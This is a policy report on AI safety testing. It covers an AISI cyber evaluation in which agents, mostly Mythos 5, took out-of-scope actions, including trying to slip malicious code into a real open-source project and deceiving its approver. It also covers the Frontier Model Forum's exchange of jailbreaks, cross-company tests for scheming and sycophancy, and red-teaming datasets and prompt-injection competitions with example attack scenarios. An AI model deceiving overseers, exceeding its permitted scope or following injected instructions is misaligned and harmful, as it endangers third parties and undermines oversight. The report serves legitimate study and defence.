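The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

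In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. AISI also could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

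The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. Real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught the agents days earlier, but AISI had none.

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do online, because it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so these errors do not fully explain the behaviour.

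Anthropic describes four comparable incidents in cyber evaluations built by another partner, in which Claude was mistakenly connected to the open internet after being told it had no access. AISI had granted access on purpose, so better checks on network settings would have prevented the partner's incidents but not AISI's.

Anyone who receives a reduced-safeguard model must therefore do some of the work of the missing safeguards. Besides keeping the model confidential, the recipient has to set technical limits on what it can reach, monitor it while it runs, and reconsider both precautions whenever a more capable model arrives. The recipient also has obligations to people who never agreed to take part in a test. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted others who were affected. It also planned an independent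 review by METR.

The published memorandum with Google DeepMind has terms for personal data but none for containing a model, monitoring it or reporting an accident. Future agreements could add these terms and also require the developer to warn testers how a model behaves with its safeguards off. Testers could fairly object to very strict limits, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger. AISI addresses this by allowing only the connections that a particular test needs.

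AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

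### The dispute over who tests first

While those changes were under way, AISI also lost access to at least one new model. The US government was playing a growing role in deciding who received models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays an August CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was choosing which organisations got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House called the companies' participation voluntary.

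In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but did not give AISI access to it. The company limited the model to a set of American organisations and said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

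On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

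How the companies responded is less clear. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, but it declined to comment on the request. Kelly, relying on Politico's reporting, counted the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. OpenAI also declined to comment, and none of these accounts shows that it withheld Sol or Luna.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The September reports had not named Google DeepMind as a recipient of the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times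 published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan confirmed the outcome on the record the following day. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), he said that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models. But he cautioned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

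A named British minister is the source for the restoration, and Anthropic's announcement documents the limits on Mythos 5.1. The reports of the request rely on unnamed officials and quote no named American official or company confirming that it was made or withdrawn. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published later, on 2 December, fits Narayan's account because it draws on pre-deployment testing. It does not settle the matter, because some or all of that testing may predate the dispute.

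The American position has some logic, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before other countries get the model. AISI loses little by testing second if the company postpones its launch until both governments have finished. But if the launch date is fixed, every day of American testing shortens AISI's time, and its findings may arrive too late to change the product. The public would lose too, since AISI still publishes results on named American models.

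### Sharing between governments

Governments without access to an unreleased model may still learn from a government that has it. AISI helped launch an international network of similar institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare ways of testing models and try to agree on good practice, most recently at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

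The network has also run joint tests, including an exercise on AI agents published in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. The fraud and leakage tests covered nine languages, which would be hard for one institute to do well alone. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the exercise did more to improve testing methods than to evaluate particular models.

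Britain's closest testing relationship has been with the United States. Their 2024 agreement covered shared access to models, joint tests and staff exchanges, and led to joint evaluations that year. When the two countries tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they didn't need early access because the model was already public.

Britain's newer agreements are mostly about sharing knowledge. Under an MOU signed in May 2026, Britain and Australia aim to share information on AI's abilities and risks, exchange good testing practice and do joint research (Australian Government, 2026). Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security the following month.

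On 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible security standards and regular exchanges on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The two countries can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This could be useful to Canada, because an ordinary research agreement offers no safe way to send findings that are too dangerous to publish.

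The commitments on joint work are less firm. The two governments will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not provide for either government to share a model that a company has supplied. Canada's institute would probably still have to ask the developer for access if it wanted to test an unreleased model itself.

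## Information sharing among AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum

Rival AI companies also share safety data, though they mostly exchange knowledge about their models and seldom the models themselves. The main channel is a voluntary agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Only the members know what they have shared through it, so outsiders rely on the FMF's short announcements, its director's testimony to Congress and press reports about one use of the agreement.

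### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced on 28 March 2025 that all its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement, but the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, does not name them. The best source for the names is *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF executive director's statement to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. He listed six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and said that all of them were party to the agreement. The list does not include xAI, which has a testing agreement with the US government, or any Chinese developer.

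The FMF spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. During that time it tried something simpler. When Anthropic published research on jailbreaks, or OpenAI published a report on people misusing its products, the FMF made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about it. That only sped up the spread of public information. The agreement also covers what companies have not published, in three categories:

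- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Members may share jailbreaks, other inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and cases of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share who they suspect, how the attack works and the technical traces it leaves.
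- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. Members may share what they learn about a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

One case can involve all three kinds of information. Suppose a company finds that a group has used a new jailbreak to get its model's help with a dangerous pathogen. The jailbreak is a vulnerability, and knowing about it would help another company repair its own model. The details of the group's accounts are threat information, which would help the other company look for the same people among its customers. The discovery that the model's advice was accurate concerns a capability, and would help the other company decide what to test for.

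The FMF deliberately limits the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety. The agreement probably does not cover the more everyday harms that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude, such as leaving people with false beliefs about their lives. The FMF has not described any duty to share a particular finding, or any deadline for doing so. A member could therefore learn from the others' attack records while contributing few of its own, although in a group of six the others might well notice.

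### What the members have exchanged

In a progress update of 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The repositories are probably the most useful of these, because a company can fix the weaknesses they reveal and then run the whole collection against each new model to check whether any have returned.

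Members also used the exchange to work on dual-use prompts, which could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about how a toxin affects cells might come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. The FMF has written guidance on how models should answer such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and has created datasets for testing them. Handling these prompts is harder than blocking a known jailbreak, because a model that refuses too often is less useful to legitimate users. By sharing information, companies can at least find out whether their rivals refuse the same kinds of requests.

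The update contains no figures, so readers cannot tell how many jailbreaks were shared, how long a company took to warn the others, how often a shared attack worked on another member's model, or how quickly anyone fixed the problem. It also describes no attack that the exchange helped to stop. The FMF has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but a total or a typical response time would help an attacker little. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should focus on "signal rather than volume", and he is right that many minor reports would prove little. The share of attacks that worked on a second company's model, and the time that company took to block them, would be much better evidence.

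AISI found that known weaknesses and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. This gives some reason to doubt that the exchange is working well, since a good exchange between companies should catch these problems. But AISI did not name the developers, so they may not belong to the FMF, and some of the tests may have come before the agreement.

It is also unclear how much the third category has helped anyone outside the group. Meserole argued that nobody should have been surprised by the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because they followed a trend. Early in 2025, for example, researchers forecast that the best score on a difficult software-engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%. He acknowledged that policymakers had been fairly unaware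 of the trend, and concluded that existing sharing channels needed strengthening. One could also conclude that the companies that knew most about the trend already had a private channel for discussing it, and that this did little to prepare governments.

### Non-members and governments

The FMF's original mandate was broader than an exchange among six companies. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the aim as a trusted mechanism between industry, civil society and government. In the February update, the FMF said it planned to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up further channels with governments and others "as needed". It also wanted its procedures to fit with any incident-reporting systems. It named no companies or governments and set no dates. Four months later, Meserole's testimony mentioned no outside participants. For links with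 the US government, he pointed to the companies' own arrangements with CAISI.

Expansion is difficult because the developers that would gain most from a library of known attacks are those with the weakest defences, and members may trust them least to keep it secret. Sharing with a government also raises the worry that the information might not stay private. Meserole asked for clear guidance on when the public could obtain material that a company had volunteered to an agency, and on what antitrust and export control laws allow companies to share. Until companies have that guidance, they may prefer to deal with CAISI individually, under terms each has negotiated.

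### Evidence of distillation

The most specific report of companies using the FMF's exchange concerns copying models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but Meserole gave the issue its own section in his testimony two months later, which shows that the FMF takes it seriously.

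Sharing would help companies detect large-scale copying. Someone who wants millions of answers may spread the requests over many accounts and several companies, so that no one company sees anything very unusual. If one company shared information about suspicious accounts, or about the kinds of questions that copiers ask, the others could look for the same pattern. Such information also fits the agreement's second category fairly well, if large-scale copying counts as unauthorised access.

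Meserole argued that it is a safety measure. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer of the student model then releases its weights, anyone can use those abilities without restriction, and the original model's developer cannot monitor these users or close their accounts. He added that foreign governments could use copied abilities to attack the United States. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) also reported that the American companies saw imitations of their chatbots as a possible national security threat.

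The commercial motive is just as clear. A company that has paid to train a leading model does not want a competitor to reproduce much of it cheaply and undercut its prices, even if the copy is perfectly safe. Some students and small businesses benefit from cheap models they can run themselves, and they would be worse off if three of the largest American developers succeeded in shutting competitors out.

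Both motives are probably real, and both favor sharing when a dangerous model is released without safeguards. The safety case for sharing is weak when the copier is a responsible company that adds good safeguards of its own, or when the copied skill is something like writing advertisements, but the commercial case is just as strong. The joint US-British test of Kimi K3 partly supports Meserole's concern, because that Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated cyberattack. However, the test did not examine how Moonshot AI had trained the model, so it is evidence of the danger of weak safeguards but not of distillation.

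It would help outsiders to know whether members share evidence about every copier or only about those whose models could do serious harm. The narrower sharing fits the agreement's stated purpose much better. It is also a little awkward for the FMF that its members had so much money at stake in the best-known use of its safety exchange.

### The model from cybersecurity

Companies in other industries have warned each other about attacks for much longer. After a 1998 directive from President Clinton, several American industries set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes them as hubs for the owners and operators of infrastructure such as water, finance and healthcare. Typically, a member that has been attacked tells the centre, whose analysts check the report, remove the victim's name if asked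 and warn the other members.

The FMF's exchange has a similar aim to these centres and borrows their term "cyber-threat indicators", but it differs from them in three important ways. A bank that learns the internet address behind an attack can block it in minutes, while a developer that learns of a new jailbreak may have to retrain a filter or the model itself, then check that the fix has not made the model refuse ordinary requests. Anonymity is also harder to offer, because a large ISAC can hide one victim among hundreds of members, but the details of a report from one of six AI companies may reveal its source. Finally, ISAC members are mostly users of technology who share warnings about other people's faulty products, whereas FMF members have to tell competitors about faults in their own.

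In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the Department of Homeland Security would create and run it, and that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. Its role would have differed from the FMF's.

| | FMF exchange | Sector ISAC | Proposed AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
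| Who takes part | Six AI developers | Owners and operators in one sector | AI companies, government and operators across sectors |
| What they share | Flaws in models, attacks on them and dangerous capabilities | Threats to the sector's systems | Security threats linked to AI |
| Government's role | None announced | Usually a partner | Homeland Security leads |
| Status | In use since 2025 | Long established | No launch date as of February 2026 |

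Progress was slow. On 3 February 2026, when the FMF's exchange was almost a year old, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through government. He said he knew of no timeline. Officials had not decided how government and industry would share leadership, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen also hoped to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to build a parallel group later.

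The centre does not appear to have opened since. In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had ordered the month before, but CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* does not describe it as a replacement for the centre. An AI company that discovers a new way to jailbreak a chatbot would still have no obvious government centre through which to warn water companies or hospitals that use similar chatbots.

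Several organisations doubt that a new centre is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC), argues for using the existing centres, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. Both run channels that a new centre might compete with. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, objects more broadly that government-managed clearinghouses have failed to deliver timely information that companies can act on. It also calls the legal obstacles to sharing technical threat data a myth, whereas the FMF has asked for clearer antitrust guidance.

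The strength of these objections depends on how new the threats turn out to be. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that AI-assisted phishing might just be phishing, or that something about it might be "fundamentally different". Existing ISACs could handle familiar threats, but few of their members could diagnose or repair a jailbreak or a poisoned dataset. The FMF's members have those skills but share information only with one another, so the proposal identified a real gap between the companies that build models and the organisations that depend on them.

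### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that these would not interfere with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results on 27 August.

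OpenAI tested whether the Claude models resisted jailbreaks, made things up, schemed, or followed the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On the tests for made-up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which limited their wrong answers but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

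Anthropic mainly used simulated situations to look for flattery, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with harm. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs.

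The scores are not a fair ranking, as OpenAI acknowledged. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, and had built its tests while working on its own. All these models are now obsolete, but the exercise is still a useful example because each company published unflattering findings about both its rival's products and its own. The FMF's exchange has never led to such disclosures. The exercise also involved little risk to trade secrets, since the models were already on sale. A similar exchange before release would do more for safety, but each company would have to show a competitor what it was about to launch.

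### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A more ambitious scheme, which borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), would have companies agree on common rules. FINRA regulates American brokerage firms, which fund it, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026) traces the idea's progress from his own proposal in April 2026 to a Google policy framework in June and an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in July. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Hassabis wanted a federally overseen body in which independent experts would review models, using tests developed with government laboratories. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

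The federal part then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

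A more detailed summary in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the federal version. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how they should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, which could duplicate CAISI's work.

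If it opens, it could fill some of the gaps in the FMF's exchange. A common rule on incidents could specify what a company must disclose and how soon, and accredited auditors could check whether it complied. But it would differ from FINRA in enforcement. FINRA can punish a broker because federal law gives it that authority. A private authority could expel a member or refuse to certify it, which would hurt the member only if customers, insurers or governments cared about the certificate. Stan notes that the new body's enforcement powers had not been set out.

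Membership was also undecided. Meta, which belongs to the FMF, and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that three leading companies would write entry rules for their smaller competitors. A sceptic who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. In late September the planners were still considering candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them.

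## Shared datasets of red-teaming attempts and jailbreaks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreak repositories that are closed to outsiders, but other collections of attacks are at least partly open. Since 2022, companies, universities and competition organisers have published records of attempts to make AI models misbehave. Developers use these records to train safeguards, and researchers use them to test whether safeguards work. The records can also help attackers, and the organisers of the largest recent competitions have kept most of the working attacks private.

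### What one record contains

A useful record covers the attempt, the model, its response, whether the attack was judged to have succeeded, and the kind of harm involved. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the records that Anthropic released that year. Each contains a transcript of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, the model's type and size, and the person's short description of their plan. The person also rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and an automatic score measures how harmless the assistant's replies were. A sample of 1,000 records is tagged by subject, such as hate speech or violence.

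Attacks on agents, AI systems that act for a user through tools such as email or a calendar, need longer records because the harm may come from what the agent does rather than what it writes. Others can repeat the attack on another model only if the record includes the tools the agent had, the messages or files it read, and the actions it took.

Anthropic collected its records partly to train safer models. At each turn the assistant offered two replies, and the person chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used the scores in two ways. With rejection sampling, the assistant drafted 16 replies and showed only the two highest-scoring ones. With reinforcement learning, Anthropic adjusted the assistant's weights so that it tended to write higher-scoring replies. Both methods made the largest assistant harder to attack,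 although the rejection-sampling version was often harmless only because it avoided the question.

Researchers can also use saved attacks to test new models. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, decides which attacks worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Repeating the test on later models gives a rough measure of progress if the judge stays the same and the attacks still resemble what real attackers do.

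### The first public collections

Anthropic's collection contains 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. The attacks are less varied than their number implies, because about 50 people produced some 80% of them. Some workers, who were paid per task, reused a template with a word or two changed. Anthropic's staff also found a type of role-play attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.

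In August 2023 several developers let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. A White House article, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), described this as the first public event of its kind. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), counted 2,244 participants and listed models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That is about 74 messages each, many of which must have been part of a longer conversation. Participants found ordinary errors and biases as well as ways past safeguards. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, one model discriminated against a job candidate based on caste, and another result referred to a 28th Amendment to the US Constitution, which does not exist.

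*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, took its attacks from ordinary chat logs rather than from recruited attackers. The researchers searched two public collections of real conversations and found about 17,000 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly protected model. They used GPT-4 to identify the tricks in these prompts and grouped about 105,000 examples into 5,688 distinct tactics. They then had AI models combine two to seven tactics at a time to disguise new harmful requests.

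The WildJailbreak dataset has about 262,000 prompts, each with a suitable response for a model to imitate. Almost half the prompts are harmless, including 78,706 that look like jailbreaks. The researchers included these because a model trained only on attacks can learn to refuse anything that looks odd.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) was designed for comparability more than size. It contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, a little over half of them new, each matched with a harmless request on the same topic. Researchers can submit the attacks they used to get a model to answer the harmful requests, and a public repository stores the prompt, the response, the number of tries and the judge's verdict. Everyone uses the same settings and the same judge. The repository is also useful as an archive because websites that used to collect jailbreaks had gone offline.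 Within two months, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using parts of JailbreakBench.

### The 2025 agent competition

In spring 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger exercise aimed at agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls it the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. AISI sponsored it alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and prizes totaled $171,800. Over a month, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models from eight developers without knowing which model they faced. Several of the models had not yet been released. Such a competition also gives participants permission to attack, which someone probing a product alone may lack.

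The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule that the participant tries to make the agent break. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant has to obtain another patient's information. This is a direct attack, because the person talking to the agent is the attacker. In another, a calendar assistant looks up local events for its user. The participant writes the description of one event and uses it to try to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for 2025. This is prompt injection, and the user is the victim.

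Depending on the scenario, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, three AI models voted on whether it had broken the rule, or both. Participants who disagreed with a verdict could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to a person at AISI.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues report a higher overall rate, 12.7%, because they divide by the number of user sessions, which was smaller than the number of attempts. By that measure, prompt injection worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Participants eventually got every model to produce every type of misbehaviour they tried to elicit.

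These percentages don't measure an ordinary user's risk of harm. The participants were attacking for money, with immediate feedback and many tries, whereas most emails and web pages that an agent reads contain no attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 10,000 hides an injection and that 3.4% of injections work. Attackers would then hijack an agent about 3.4 times for every million documents it read. The overall rate also includes direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker.

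The 3.4% success rate can understate the danger from a determined attacker. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. In practice, skilled attackers do better and can reuse whatever works. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With 10 to 100 tries per scenario, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

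Those 4,700 attacks make up the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Zou and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that they are releasing it, but the body of the paper describes a private leaderboard, meant to stop developers from training on the attacks and criminals from copying them. They published five of the scenarios in detail, the instructions for an AI judge and shortened examples of common strategies. Other researchers can therefore see how the test works, but they don't have most of its contents.

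### The 2026 collection

Gray Swan followed this with a competition devoted to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer attempts but a stricter definition of success. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in its final message to the user. A successful attack might make an email assistant hide a contract deadline and then present a normal-looking summary of the inbox.

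The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had proposed the competition and advised on its design, so the ranking warrants some caution. But the participants did not know which model they were attacking, and Opus also did best when Gray Swan later ran a fixed set of attacks against every model.

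The second competition used different scenarios, usually required concealment and left out direct attacks, so comparing this 3.2% with the 3.4% from 2025 doesn't show whether agents improved.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection. The conditions did favour the attackers, since participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked some vendors to switch off their usual filters. But the rates average good and bad attempts together, so someone using only the best attacks would do far better. Gray Swan's benchmark includes 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

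Attacks on weak models transferred much less well. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a 0% success rate on Opus. A large set of attacks on weak models may therefore be less useful to a leading developer than a few dozen attacks on a strong one.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, for prompt injection against agents as companies deploy them. Reflection is sponsoring the contest with other frontier developers. Testing deployed products should show what real attackers face better than testing models without their filters.

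### Open, gated and closed release

The people who run these collections have to decide whether to publish the attacks openly, share them with people who apply, or restrict them to a fixed group.

| | Open | Gated by application | Closed to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Any developer can train and test on the attacks | Approved developers can use them, perhaps after a delay | Members can get recent attacks, and other developers get none |
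| Attackers | Can copy whatever still works | Must get past the gatekeeper or find a leak | Must steal the attacks or find their own |
| Independent researchers | Can check the results and build on them | Can do so if approved, within the terms of access | Depend on what members choose to publish |

Anthropic publicly released its red-teaming data in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues reasoned that few groups could afford to repeat the work, which had cost at least $60,000 in crowdworkers' pay and at least ten times that with engineering and computing included. They also recognized that someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or find weaknesses in products already in use, and that journalists could embarrass the company with the worst examples. After consulting academics and people at three other companies, they decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, but they regretted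 having no neutral forum for discussing the decision.

Chao and colleagues also published their attacks, after first showing them to leading AI companies. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that most of the information the attacks were meant to elicit was available through search engines, and that developers could use the attacks to train safer models. The argument about search engines is reasonable for chatbots that answer questions, but much weaker for agents, because a working prompt injection can make an agent send an attacker money without eliciting any secret information.

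The DEF CON organisers planned to give their data to researchers in September 2023 and to the public in August 2024. A delay like this gives developers time to fix what participants found. The organisers still called the dataset "semi-public" in a later report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, although it was available through the GitHub page of Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers.

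The 2026 competition combined all three approaches:

- Anyone can download the scenarios and the software for running them, without the attacks.
- Anyone can also download 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.
- Researchers can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks.
- Each participating company receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.
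- AISI and CAISI receive everything.

This arrangement keeps the most dangerous attacks away from the public. For companies that sell closed models, the 95 public attacks are the safest ones to publish, but they are less safe for people who use Qwen. They also reveal little about how to break a well-defended model. A researcher who asks for an evaluation learns how a model scored but may not learn why.

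The companies also miss out. Under these terms, only Anthropic and the two governments receive the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, though these would be very useful to developers whose models are easier to break. Anthropic has good reason not to want its rivals to hold working attacks on its best model. The two government institutes could warn other developers about an attack that works widely, but Dziemian and colleagues do not describe any arrangement for this.

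Publishing the scenarios alone still helps both attackers and defenders. *Agent Against Agent*, from August 2026, describes how researchers used 20 of the 41 scenarios to train an automated attacker and the other 21 to test it. They did not need Gray Swan's attacks, because their system could produce its own. Withholding attacks therefore means a capable attacker needs some extra time and computing power, but does not stop them. Independent researchers would benefit a good deal if Gray Swan also set a date for publishing its older attacks, after developers had dealt with them.

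### Technical limits

Attacks become less effective as developers change their models. Chao and colleagues tried the most popular template from a public jailbreak website on four models. It worked for 90% of the harmful requests on Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, and for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was well known. GPT-4 would get a perfect score on a test made up of such attacks, yet a newer method in the same study succeeded against the model 78% of the time.

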